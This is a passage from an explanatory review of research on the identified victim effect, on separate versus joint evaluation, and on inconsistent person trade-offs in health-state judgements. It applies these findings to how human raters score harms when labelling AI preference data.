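*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online. After exclusions, 1,835 remained, about half of them in the four conditions that matched the original. Participants imagined they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give towards a $500,000 treatment.

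| Average amount offered | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, second study (shekels) | 53 | 36 | 30 | 45 |
| Majumder and colleagues (dollars, at most 5) | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.70 |

In the replication, a name and photograph made no significant difference to the amounts people offered for one child or for eight, or to their distress or compassion. The replicators calculated that the original gap between the identified and unidentified single child was 0.62 standard deviations. Their own estimate was −0.05, with a range of plausible values from −0.23 to 0.13. That range excludes an effect of the original size, but not one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

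In the replication, identifying the victims didn't affect how much participants offered. But participants also offered no more for eight children than for one, although the same $500,000 would save eight times as many lives, so one kind of inconsistency remained.

The victims' nationality did affect how much participants offered. In additional conditions, Majumder and colleagues described the identified children as either American or Russian. Participants offered $2.94 for one American child and $2.58 for one Russian child. For groups of eight, they offered $2.80 for American children and $2.22 for Russian children. A description can therefore change people's judgements through the facts it contains, even if being described has no effect in itself. A developer who finds that raters treat named victims differently would need to check whether the names suggest a nationality.

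Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, examined the appeals used in *Sympathy and callousness*. Rokia's appeal had a photograph, told a story, was only about a child and explained that the money would go to her. The statistical appeal was a list of facts about adults and children, with no photograph and no explanation of how a donation would help. Any of these differences could have raised donations.

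In their first study, 924 people considered an appeal for one poor mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or millions with one shown as an example. The second, with 1,085 people, used a story similar to Rokia's and changed only whether it was about one girl or about "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version appeared with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Neither study found a significant difference in feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or support for government aid.

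### Reasons the newer studies might have missed an effect

Promising imaginary money is easier than giving cash, so people might not need a sympathetic victim to be generous. Majumder and colleagues used imaginary earnings, and Hart and colleagues asked what people would donate if they won $50 in a draw. This objection is reasonable when comparing these two studies with *Sympathy and callousness*, where people gave away cash they had just received. It is weaker when comparing them with Kogut and Ritov's second study, which was also hypothetical but found an effect. Hart and colleagues also cite a test with real fundraising letters in which people responded no differently to an identifiable victim than to statistics.

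**Ceiling effects.** The replication limited donations to $5, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum. The limit hides any effect among people who would have given more, and about 36% of participants in the condition with identified American children offered the full $5. If a photograph mainly leads generous people to give even more, the replication would have missed it. But identification made no difference to the same participants' ratings of their distress, which a dollar limit can't affect. *Sympathy and callousness* also had a $5 limit and found large differences.

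The replication slightly distorted the original photographs, replaced Israeli names with American ones and recruited online workers instead of students in Jerusalem. Any of these changes might have affected the result. Majumder and colleagues list a 2022 study by other researchers in which the advantage of a single victim was barely significant among Israelis. Among Swedes, it appeared in what they said they would give but not in what they actually gave. If the effect depends on particular photographs or a particular population, it is much less useful for predicting how raters hired by an AI company will behave.

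By contrast, the changes Hart and colleagues made were the purpose of their experiment. Their result suggests that if Rokia's original appeal did raise extra money, the reason may have been the story format or the promise that the money would reach her, rather than the fact that she was one identified girl. It doesn't show that the appeal raised no extra money.

Hart and colleagues designed their studies to detect effects about twice as large as Lee and Feeley's average, so they may also have had too few participants to detect a small effect.

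Lee and Feeley are more optimistic and think the effect is real but limited to certain appeals. It looked reliable mainly with a single victim, a photographed child in poverty, someone with little responsibility for their situation, or a request for money. But dividing 41 results by many characteristics will probably produce some subgroup that looks reliable by chance. One version of the second study by Hart and colleagues met all of these conditions and found no effect.

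These studies suggest that identifying a victim raises donations by little or nothing on average. The early estimates were almost certainly far too high. The older finding that donors favour named or pictured victims is therefore not enough reason to assume that preference labels favour them too.

Harm ratings could still show an effect that donations don't, since scoring how bad something is may be closer to reporting a feeling than to spending money. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes experiments in which identification raised reported emotion each time the researchers measured it, but never raised the amount people said they would donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer increased emotion and reduced donations, compared with a description of the hospital's work. It is only a guess that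 harm ratings would follow emotion in this way, especially as neither Majumder's team nor Hart's found any effect on emotion.

### What the average leaves unknown about each rater

The average effect can be near zero even when many people judge inconsistently. Suppose 100 raters score the same harmful request twice, once with an anonymous victim and once with a named child. Twenty raters score the version with the named child 15 points higher. Another 20 score it 15 points lower, perhaps because they suspect someone is trying to manipulate them. The other 60 give both versions the same score. The average difference is zero, but 40 of the 100 raters gave different scores to what may be the same harm.

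The experiments in this section can't reveal such a pattern, because each person saw only one version. The spread of the answers gives a slight clue. In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, offers for the single child had a standard deviation of $1.94 when the child was identified and $2.05 when the child was not. If identification had pushed many people strongly in opposite directions, offers would probably have varied more for the identified child. But the spread could also stay the same if generous people gave less to an identified child and less generous people gave more.

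Hart and colleagues cite research suggesting that less analytical people respond more to an individual victim, while donors who want their money to do the most good may respond better to statistics. A company that hires raters with unusual training or motives might therefore get a different average than these experiments did.

A rater may favour identified victims, but not enough to choose them over a larger number of unidentified ones. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, separates two questions that earlier work often mixed up: whether people prefer to save three identified patients over three unidentified ones, and whether they prefer to save one identified patient over three unidentified ones. Someone who gives an identified patient twice the weight of an unidentified one will answer yes to the first and no to the second. Across studies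 about childhood cancer and COVID-19, Erlandsson found that people did not prefer to save fewer identified patients over more unidentified ones.

To test whether a particular rater is consistent, a developer would have to show that rater both versions of the same case, and repeat each version because a single changed answer could be an ordinary slip. The two versions would need to be far apart and mixed in with other items, because a rater who notices the comparison may answer differently than they would have if they had seen either case alone. When Small and colleagues put the statistics next to Rokia's story, gifts to her fell by 95 cents on average.

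## Judging cases one at a time or side by side

A rater who scores a harmful request usually sees only that request, while a rater who makes a pairwise choice sees two items together. Psychologists call judging items one at a time "separate evaluation" and judging them together "joint evaluation". The same person can rank the same two cases differently under each, so a developer's choice of label format may affect which victims the labels favour. The evidence comes from experiments on shopping, donations and imagined aid projects, not from AI outputs.

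### Why a number means little by itself

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary would pay more. This reversal between the two formats was statistically significant, although the difference among students who saw only one dictionary was not significant on its own.

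Hsee's explanation is that most students have no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people see one item, they rely on the features they can judge without a comparison. When they see two dictionaries side by side, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give size more weight.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports another of Hsee's experiments, about hiring a programmer. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to a graduate with excellent grades who had written 10 programs in the required language, or $26,800 to one with weaker grades who had written 70. Students who saw both offered the first candidate $31,200 and the second $33,200. When Hsee asked whether they knew how good each figure was, students were far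 more confident about the grades than about the number of programs.

When people judge a case on its own, how much a number affects their judgment depends on what else they know. Suppose two applicants, judged separately, score 590 and 610 on an admissions test. People who know only that higher scores are better will rate them about equally, but people who also know that the average is 600 will think one applicant good and the other poor. If people know the best and worst possible scores, every difference in score affects their ratings, and the effect is larger when the range is narrow.

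The examples that mark the two ends of the PluriHarms scale help a rater judge severity, but they don't show what number of victims is large. Still, people know more about deaths than about dictionary entries, and they can see that eight deaths are terrible without a second case for comparison. The account therefore predicts that separate scores will respond to the number of victims, but only weakly.

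When people judge options separately, they can even rate the larger one lower. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact dishes above a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. The invented figures below show how something similar could happen with harm labels. A rater considers one accident that injures a girl, described in a paragraph, and another that injures eight children, mentioned in one line. The rater's score for each accident is the sum of points for how vivid the harm is and points for the number of victims.

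| Points from one rater | One child, described | Eight children, not described |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 60 | 40 |
| Number of victims, when the rater sees one case | 5 | 10 |
| **Total, one case at a time** | **65** | **50** |
| Number of victims, when the rater sees both cases | 5 | 40 |
| **Total, side by side** | **65** | **80** |

The rater gives the girl's accident the higher harm score but picks the other case as worse when both are shown together. A reward model fitted to such scores would therefore rank the two cases in the opposite order from one fitted to the choices.

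### One child or seven

Kogut and Ritov (2005) looked for this kind of reversal with real money in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*. They let 185 students in Jerusalem donate some of the 20 shekels they had just earned. The money would help sick children, whom the appeal identified by name, age and photograph. Some students read about one child, some about a group of seven, and the rest about both on the same page. The group photo left out the single child, so preferring the one child did not mean ignoring a larger group that included the same child.

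| Average gift in shekels | To the one child | To the seven | Total per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students saw one case only | 9.50 | 5.60 | 9.50 or 5.60 |
| Students saw both and could give to both | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Students saw both and could give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

Among students who saw only one case, those who saw the single child gave significantly more than those who saw the group of seven. Students who could give to both divided their money about evenly, and 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same amount to the child and the group. When students could help only one of the two, the group received significantly more. Kogut and Ritov write that 43 chose the group and 19 the single child. These counts must include students who gave nothing, because about a third of those in this condition didn't give.

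When students had to choose between the single child and the seven children, the average gift to the single child dropped by three quarters. The average gift to the seven children did not increase. It was 5.60 shekels when students saw them alone and 5.29 when students had to choose. Students who saw both cases gave less in total than students who saw only the single child. The lesson about identified victims in the previous section also worked by lowering gifts to the single child.

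The result in the top row of the table is the least certain. It comes from about 30 students per group, and Majumder and colleagues found no advantage for a single child when they repeated a similar experiment with a much larger sample. If that advantage isn't real, there is no true reversal. Instead, people may pay little attention to the number of victims when they see one case, and more when they see several.

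There is better evidence that people respond to numbers when they see several cases. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports three online experiments in which 1,348 people responded to multiple appeals for groups of different sizes, up to 12 people. Participants donated more to larger groups, whether the appeals came in ascending or random order and whether or not they saw an overview at the start. The result also held when the researchers added an appeal for one individual. Meier suggests that seeing several appeals together also explains the GoFundMe results.

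People who label AI data also judge many items in one sitting. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones. Harm scores probably fall somewhere between the two ends. If so, a score depends partly on which items the labeler has just seen. A request that endangers eight people may look worse right after one that endangers a single person than right after one that endangers 10,000.

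### Ratings and forced choices

Erlandsson tested the effect of format more thoroughly than anyone else cited here. Across ten studies, 9,187 people judged imaginary medical projects. Some rated one project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and others had to choose one of two. In two of the studies, one project would treat a single identified patient and the other would treat three unidentified patients at the same cost.

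| Average rating | One identified patient | Three unidentified patients |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood cancer, separate | 80 | 80 |
| Childhood cancer, side by side | 63 | 87 |
| COVID-19, separate | 56 | 60 |
| COVID-19, side by side | 49 | 77 |

When people had to choose, 87% in both studies picked the three unidentified patients. Numbers still affected separate ratings, with projects for three identified patients scoring 7 points higher than projects for one in one study and 14 points higher in the other. When both projects treated three patients, separate ratings were higher for identified patients, by 8 points in the cancer study and 10 in the COVID-19 study, although people set aside similar shares of a budget for each project. This gives some support to the earlier guess that identifying victims could affect ratings of harm even where it doesn't affect donations.

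Erlandsson explains the pattern with the psychologists Li and Hsee's distinction between how easy a feature is to evaluate alone and how easy it is to justify as a reason for a decision. A patient's name and story affect people without any comparison, but few people would defend letting two more patients go untreated because of them. The number of patients is harder to evaluate alone but much easier to defend as a reason.

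Joint evaluation makes other differences easier to see as well as the difference in numbers, so it doesn't always favour the larger number. When people rated projects separately, treating four patients now and treating six patients in a year scored almost the same (69 and 70). Side by side, the scores were 80 and 71, and 80% of those who had to choose chose to treat the four now. The comparison drew more attention to the delay than to the two extra patients. People also still gave higher ratings to a project with a high rescue rate. In one study, those who saw both projects rated treating four out of four patients above treating six out of 100, by 80 to 63, though slightly more than half chose the six when they had to pick.

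Having to choose can also produce preferences that ratings don't show. People rated a project for six women and a project for six men almost equally and split a budget evenly between them. Yet 78% of those who had to choose picked the women, even though Erlandsson offered a random number generator to anyone who was indifferent. In another study, people who rated two projects side by side slightly favoured treating three strangers over one relative, but 70% of those who had to choose picked the relative. A pairwise labelling task with no tie option could make indifference look like a firm and widely shared preference.

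The projects in these studies differed by only two patients, so the results don't show how people would compare one patient with thousands. The participants were also English speakers recruited online, and their decisions were hypothetical.

### Asking about one person first

In 2013, Hsee and three co-authors proposed unit asking, a method that adds a comparison to a question about a single group. Donors first say how much they would give to help one person, then how much they would give to help everyone in the group, so they can compare the second amount with the first.

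*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) tested unit asking with imaginary donations. In the first experiment, people considered a request to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from low-income families. Those who first named a sum for one child then offered an average of $90 for all 20, while those asked only about the group offered $47. In an experiment about children with cancer, the averages were $79 and $42.

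These results show that unit asking raises donations, but they don't show whether it makes people more sensitive to numbers. To test that, Moche and colleagues varied the size of the group. Without the question about a smaller unit, people offered on average $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the question, they offered $63 and $204. The average offer thus rose about 3.2 times for ten times as many children, as the square-root rule predicts. But a few very large offers strongly influenced these averages. Among people who were asked the question and offered money for 200 children, the standard deviation was $931, even after the researchers removed the most extreme answers.

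Unit asking also makes people's answers depend on the starting unit. Participants who first named a sum for five children then offered $174 for the whole group, while those who first named a sum for one child offered $93 for the same group. A developer who asked raters to score harm to one person before harm to many would also have to choose a starting unit, and on a bounded scale, if the first score was high, the second could not be much higher.

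### Millions of choices in online games

The largest sets of side-by-side choices about victims come from two online games. In one of them, the Moral Machine, players decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) found that sparing more people rather than fewer was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and the young over the old. The number of victims therefore matters to players when they see both numbers, but this result doesn't show whether they think five deaths are five times as bad as one or only slightly worse.

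MyGoodness, created by two members of the Moral Machine team, comes closer to answering that question because players must weigh numbers against other things they care about. Each player makes ten choices about how to spend an imaginary $100. One choice is between nutritious meals for ten children in North America and clean water for 25 people in northern Africa. Other choices let players keep the money or give it to a relative.

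The preprint on the results, *Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide*, covers more than 2.7 million decisions by 257,000 people in 203 countries. On average, helping at least three strangers outweighed even the strongest effects of giving to oneself, and helping at least six strangers outweighed even the strongest effects of giving to a relative. The effect of identifying a victim varied widely between scenarios and often reversed. But a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, lists the identified victim effect among the findings that the game replicated. Both can be true if players favoured identified victims on average but not in many individual scenarios.

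Reviewing the preprint in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, Bekkers (2026) objects that the players chose to take part and are probably unusual. Many came from the Moral Machine, where they had just been deciding whose lives to save, and only about 8% of its 2.3 million players went on to MyGoodness. Half of those who completed a survey were under 24. With millions of decisions, the averages are precise for these players, but they may not hold for people in general.

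Almost all the choices were also hypothetical. Real money was at stake only in the first three weeks, when two players could win $1,000 to spend as they had chosen. Players made 18,820 decisions in those weeks, less than 1% of the total. Bekkers suspects that people were more generous to strangers than they would be with their own money, and recommends comparing the early decisions with the later ones. If so, it would take more than three strangers to outweigh a real payment to oneself.

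The numbers may also partly reflect distrust of charities, because some scenarios set direct help for one person against help for many through a named charity. MIT Media Lab's *MyGoodness* quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the game's two creators, as believing that "saving the greatest number of lives is the right thing to do". According to the game's own description, players finish with a summary of their "goodness" and how it compares with other people's. Anyone who guesses what counts as goodness can choose accordingly, as raters might if a company's labelling instructions hint at the answer it wants.

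### Which errors each format invites

Side-by-side choices are better for getting raters to notice how many people an outcome affects, but only if the two items differ in that number. In RLHF they often don't, because raters usually compare two answers to the same request. If the request is about poisoning a reservoir, both answers may threaten the same city, so comparing them doesn't make the city's size easier to judge. In the collapsed-building example in the first section, by contrast, the two answers help different numbers of people.

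A choice also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one option, and adding raters doesn't necessarily fix this. If everyone picks the larger group, the labels are the same whether that group has three patients or 3,000. Scores can record how strong the preference is, but a rater who can't tell whether a number is large may mostly be scoring how vivid or severe the harm seems.

Seeing two cases together doesn't remove the influence of a story either. When both projects in Erlandsson's studies would treat three patients, 73% of participants chose the one with identified patients in the cancer study, and 65% did in the COVID-19 study. Participants favored the project that would treat more patients when the numbers differed, but the descriptions were short and participants had to repeat the key facts before answering. A chatbot's answer can describe one patient for three paragraphs and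 mention the other 200 in half a sentence. A rater who skims two such answers may never compare the numbers, even though both are on the screen.

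## Trading a severe harm to few against a mild harm to many

Most of the experiments so far varied the number of victims or how much people knew about them, while the harm stayed the same. The collapsed building in the first section is harder to judge because one woman will die and thirty other people have broken bones. To compare those outcomes, a rater needs some idea of how many broken bones are as bad as a death. Health economists have asked people for numbers like this for decades, because a health service with a fixed budget must choose between treating conditions of very different severity. The evidence in this section comes from their surveys, not from AI outputs.

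### Three ways to ask how bad a condition is

In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001) asked 20 people, most of them students in Philadelphia, three kinds of question about health conditions, including blindness, deafness, blindness in one eye, and combined blindness and deafness.

In the **person trade-off** task, participants said how many people doctors would have to cure of blindness in one eye to do as much good as curing ten people of blindness in both. An answer of 40 implies that blindness in one eye is a quarter as bad as blindness in both.

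For the analog scale, participants drew an arrow to the point where each condition belonged on a line from 0 ("No impairment") to 100 ("Blind-and-deaf"). They were told that a gap of two units should represent twice as large a difference as a gap of one.

**Magnitude estimation.** Participants filled in the blank in sentences such as "Blind is ___ times as bad as One-blind."

The three methods gave very different answers, although they should agree. Someone who puts blindness at 50 on the line should also say that being both blind and deaf is twice as bad as being blind, and that curing 20 blind people does as much good as curing 10 people who are both blind and deaf. The table converts each method's average score into a number of people.

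| People who count the same as 10 who are blind and deaf | Analog scale | Person trade-off | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind in both eyes | 13 | 26 | 57 |
| Blind in one eye | 29 | 42 | 94 |

The analog scale makes mild conditions look worse than other methods do. Baron and colleagues mention an earlier survey that asked about a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which hurts about once a month until the patient takes an aspirin. On a scale from normal health to death, respondents rated the cyst about a twelfth as bad as dying. The harm scores in PluriHarms also come from a bounded line with a labelled example at each end, so they may exaggerate mild harms in the same way.

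### Why the rates should multiply

Suppose a rater gives each condition a severity weight, w, and judges a group's total harm by multiplying the weight by the number of people. One person with condition A then counts the same as k people with condition B when w(A) = k × w(B), so the trade-off rate k(A, B) is w(A) ÷ w(B). Multiplying this by the rate between B and C gives

[w(A) ÷ w(B)] × [w(B) ÷ w(C)] = w(A) ÷ w(C),

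which is the rate between A and C. This is the ratio consistency requirement from the first section.

The square-root rater from that section also passes, because its rates are the squares of these ratios, and squared ratios multiply in the same way. The logarithm rater failed because its direct answer was too large, whereas most people in health surveys give one that is too small.

Baron and Ubel (2002), in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments*, explain why this matters even if the answers express a view about public policy rather than about how bad each condition is. Someone might think that curing 200 people of blindness in one eye is as good as curing 50 of total blindness, and that curing those 50 is as good as saving 10 lives, but say when asked directly that the 200 cures are as good as saving 18 lives. These judgments imply that saving 12 lives is better than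 curing the 50, which is as good as curing the 200, which is better than saving 12 lives. If this person labelled AI answers that offered these options, the labels would contain a cycle that no reward model could reproduce.

### How often people pass

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, surveyed economics students twice. The first survey measured how bad each student thought three conditions were. Some students rated the conditions on an analog scale, while others said what risk they would take, or how many years of life they would give up, to avoid each one. In the second survey, each student chose between treating different numbers of patients. The researchers set the numbers so that the two options were equally good according to that student's earlier answers.

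The students' choices put 10 to 100,000 times more value on treating severely ill people than their first answers predicted. If a student's first answers implied that 12 cases of a mild condition were as bad as one death, the smallest gap would raise that number to 120. The choices also conflicted with each other. A treatment could seem ten times as beneficial as another in one scenario and a hundred times as beneficial in a different one.

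In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) wondered whether disease names were confusing people. They gave 44 master's students four long-term health states, described by a standard questionnaire instead of a diagnosis, and asked for person trade-offs between every pair of these states and death. Even after the researchers excluded students who refused to trade or ranked the states inconsistently, none of the remaining 39 met a minimum standard of ratio consistency. Their answers were no more consistent when the states were close in severity. Raising the reference group from 10 people to 100 also didn't improve consistency among the 22 students who answered both versions.

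Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, asked a broader sample of 130 York residents about age instead of severity, but the same multiplication rule applies. Participants imagined groups of people aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70 who would all die within days, and ranked the groups in the order they would give them five more years of life. They then made trade-offs between their first, third and fifth choices.

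In one version of the survey, respondents judged, on average, that treating 100 people from the fifth-ranked group was worth as much as treating 59 from the third, and that treating 100 from the third was worth as much as treating 52 from the first. Together these answers imply that treating 100 people from the fifth-ranked group is worth as much as treating 31 from the first, but when respondents compared those two groups directly, their average answer was 43.

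Very few individuals came close to passing, but the averages were more consistent. In one of the four versions of the survey, the average direct answer almost matched the implied one. In the other three, the two differed significantly until Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded people who failed a simpler check. To pass that check, a person's trade-off between the first and fifth choices had to be the most lopsided of their three trade-offs.

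This supports the averages less than it seems to. Anyone who fails the simpler check must also have given a direct answer that is less lopsided than their other two answers imply, so excluding these people removes errors in only one direction. In three of the versions, about three quarters of the remaining people still gave direct answers that were less lopsided than implied, but the minority made larger errors in the opposite direction, which offset them in the average. Labels combined from many raters could look consistent for the same reason, even if hardly any individual rater was consistent.

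The direct answers were also further from the implied ones when the fixed group had 1,000 people instead of 100. Participants may have considered the difference between the two group sizes as well as the ratio, so treating 500 people instead of 1,000 felt like a larger sacrifice than treating 50 instead of 100. A trade-off rate measured with small groups may therefore be wrong for large ones.

### From one eye to blindness and deafness

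Baron and colleagues' magnitude estimates give the clearest figures on ratio inconsistency. On average, participants judged blindness in one eye 0.138 times as bad as blindness, and blindness 0.174 times as bad as blindness with deafness. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.024 for blindness in one eye relative to blindness with deafness, but when asked to compare those two directly, participants answered 0.106 on average.

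The first two answers imply that ten people who are blind and deaf count the same as about 57 who are blind, and that ten who are blind count the same as about 72 who are blind in one eye. Ten people who are blind and deaf should then count the same as about 416 who are blind in one eye, but the direct answer puts the number at 94. If an insurer had to choose between curing ten people who are blind and deaf and curing 200 who are blind in one eye, the figure of 416 would favor curing the ten, while the figure of 94 would favor curing the 200.

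These figures are group means, which can make consistent people look inconsistent. If one rater answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and another answers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, both are perfectly consistent, because each rater's third answer is the product of the first two. But their average answers to the first two questions are 0.3 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.09, while their average direct answer to the third is 0.13.

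Baron and colleagues therefore also calculated the gap separately for each participant. On average, the direct answers were still too mild, for both magnitude estimation and person trade-offs. The inconsistency is real, but the gap between 94 and 416 may be much larger than a typical person's. When Baron and Ubel tested 114 people online, a typical person's direct answer was about two-thirds of the number implied by their other two answers. If those two answers implied that 100 mild cases were as bad as one severe case, the direct answer would be about 66.

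The analog scale did better on this test. In a second experiment with 48 people, Baron and colleagues found no significant average inconsistency on the scale, although only 15% of participants were perfectly consistent and the rest erred in both directions. But the scores failed a different test in the first experiment, where 19 of 20 participants judged that a blind person who also becomes deaf loses more than a healthy person who becomes blind. On a scale where 100 is blindness with deafness, blindness alone should score below 50, but 19 of the 20 gave it 50 or more. Baron and colleagues suspect that inflated scores help people pass the ratio test by leaving more room at the bottom of the scale for the mildest conditions. A set of harm scores could satisfy ratio consistency and still misstate how much worse one harm is than another.

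### Pointing out the inconsistency

In the second experiment, interviewers showed 22 participants where their answers conflicted. For example, if someone had said that blindness was 60% as bad as blindness with deafness, and blindness in one eye was 50% as bad as blindness, the interviewer explained that blindness in one eye should be 30% as bad as blindness with deafness. If the person's direct answer was different, the interviewer said that a health insurer wouldn't know which figure to use. The interviewer then asked whether the person could make the numbers consistent and still express their true opinion.

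The interviewers also asked whether going from normal health to blindness was a larger loss than going from blindness to blindness with deafness, and pointed out which side of 50 the score for blindness should fall on given the answer. For person trade-offs, they asked whether a rate given for ten people would also hold for one.

Nearly everyone was willing to try, though not everyone succeeded. Baron and colleagues measured inconsistency as the logarithm of the ratio between the implied and direct answers, ignoring its sign, so zero means perfect consistency. Average inconsistency fell from 1.06 to 0.46 for person trade-offs and from 0.29 to 0.07 for the analog scale. If the logarithms are natural, 1.06 means the two answers differ by a factor of about 2.9, and 0.46 means a factor of about 1.6. If they are base 10, the factors are about 11 and 2.9.

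These averages come from about 20 people, and no comparison group repeated the task without the checks. Participants also knew which numbers they had to reconcile, so some of the improvement may just be arithmetic. More encouragingly, people's analog scores and person trade-offs moved closer together: the average difference fell from 0.187 to 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this seems to be because the analog scores fell, probably in response to the check on differences, and ratio training didn't appear to contribute.

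The third experiment tested whether training on one method carries over to another. Sixty students judged one set of conditions, such as forms of paralysis, using both the analog scale and magnitude estimation. One group then received a written ratio check on their analog scores, a second received one on their magnitude estimates, and a third received none. All three groups then judged a new set of conditions, such as blindness and deafness.

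| Average inconsistency (0 is perfect) | Analog scale, before | Analog scale, after | Magnitude estimation, before | Magnitude estimation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked on the analog scale | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Checked on magnitude estimation | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| No check | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Training clearly helped with the method that students had practised. The evidence that it also helped with the untrained method is weaker. That effect was significant when the researchers combined the two trained groups, but separately it was significant only for the analog scale. Nearly half of the trained students' advantage over the untrained group came from the untrained group getting worse.

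The students may have learned to think more carefully about each comparison, or just to multiply two earlier answers before giving a third. Baron and colleagues say they don't know whether training improves judgements that people can't check for themselves. This matters to a developer who wants to correct labels partly by training raters, because raters rarely see three linked comparisons together.

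### Why the direct answers are too mild

Ratio judgments may be inconsistent because raters start from an earlier answer and change it too little when the comparison changes. In the extreme, a rater would answer "half as bad" to every question, though real raters don't do this. Those answers would be inconsistent because if harm A is half as bad as B, and B is half as bad as C, then A should be a quarter as bad as C. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) connects insufficient adjustment to a wider insensitivity to quantity. In one road-safety survey it cites, people would pay only 20% more for a device that prevented three times as many injuries. If this connection is right, ratio inconsistency is closely related to the flat answers in the bird survey.

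An effect of question order fits this account. With groups of 100, Dolan and Tsuchiya's direct answers were too mild on average when the question about the first and fifth choices came first, but not when it followed an easier comparison. A settled moral view about age shouldn't depend on question order. With groups of 1,000, though, the order made little difference.

**Scale distortion.** People may have a consistent sense of how bad each condition is but distort it when they turn it into a number. They might exaggerate differences close to normal health, as with the cyst, or avoid numbers near zero. In the second experiment by Baron and colleagues, participants made person trade-offs in both directions. Their answers implied that the milder condition was on average 0.35 times as bad as the worse one when they gave the number of people with the milder condition, and 0.40 times as bad when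 they gave the number with the worse condition. They seemed to set the number too high for whichever group they were asked about.

Both accounts predict answers that are too similar to each other, and Baron and Ubel note that their experiments can't distinguish them. The distortion could still have practical consequences. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) discusses a list Oregon made to decide which treatments its public health insurance for poorer residents would cover. The list ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness, and it ranked surgery for appendicitis about as high as dental caps. The commission that made the list stopped using cost-effectiveness as its only criterion. If people exaggerate how bad mild conditions are, cheap treatments for those conditions will rank too high on such a list.

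Oregon's officials may also have judged the list differently from how people answered the original questions. In an experiment that Baron and Ubel describe, most people chose a road-safety programme that would save 100 lives for $55 million over one that would save 30 lives for $12 million. But when others had to say how many lives the first programme would need to save for the two to be equally good, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the second programme was better. People seem to focus on the most important feature when they choose, but weigh all the features when they have to supply a number.

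Baron and Ubel suspect that the benefit to each patient is more prominent than the number of patients. If so, raters who choose between two AI answers may put more weight on the severe harm than they would if they stated a trade-off rate. The evidence for this is thin. When 70 people reviewed rankings based on their own ratings, they tended to move expensive treatments up, but the correlation was only 0.11 and 23 people changed nothing.

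People's views about fairness could lead them to give answers that break the multiplication rule. Someone who thinks every patient deserves an equal chance of treatment might count one blind person the same as one person who is blind in one eye. Someone who thinks the worst off should always come first might refuse to trade a severe case for any number of mild ones. In either case, the answers would depend too little on how severe the conditions are. Whether such answers are mistakes is a separate ethical question.

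Fairness probably isn't the main cause of ratio inconsistency. Baron and colleagues found about as much of it in magnitude estimates, which don't involve giving treatment to anyone, as in person trade-offs. When they placed each trade-off directly after the matching magnitude estimate, 14 of the 20 participants seemed willing to treat the two as the same question, but their trade-offs became no more consistent.

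Baron and Ubel also looked at answers that gave two outcomes exactly equal value. These were about twice as common when both outcomes involved saving lives, so some people may have followed a rule that all lives saved count equally. Excluding these answers slightly increased ratio inconsistency, from a factor of 1.52 to 1.60. Fairness may still help explain why the students surveyed by Ubel and colleagues gave severely ill people so much more priority than the students' own ratings predicted.

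### When a trade-off measures severity

Researchers had used person trade-offs since 1973, but nobody had worked out what a person must believe for their answers to measure the value of a treatment. In *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009) identified three conditions.

Anonymity means it doesn't matter who receives a given benefit. A rater who favours a named victim over an unnamed one in the same condition violates this principle.

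Marginality means that only each person's chances matter, not how different people's outcomes are correlated. Suppose two equally large groups of patients are in poor health. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether both groups recover or neither does. Under the other, the toss decides which group recovers. Every patient has a 50% chance either way, so a rater who satisfies marginality is indifferent between the policies. A rater who wants to be sure that at least one group recovers will prefer the second policy, which violates marginality.

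Additivity means that health improvements add up even when different people receive them. Moving one group from poor to fair health and another from fair to good is then worth the same as moving the first group from poor to good and leaving the second at fair.

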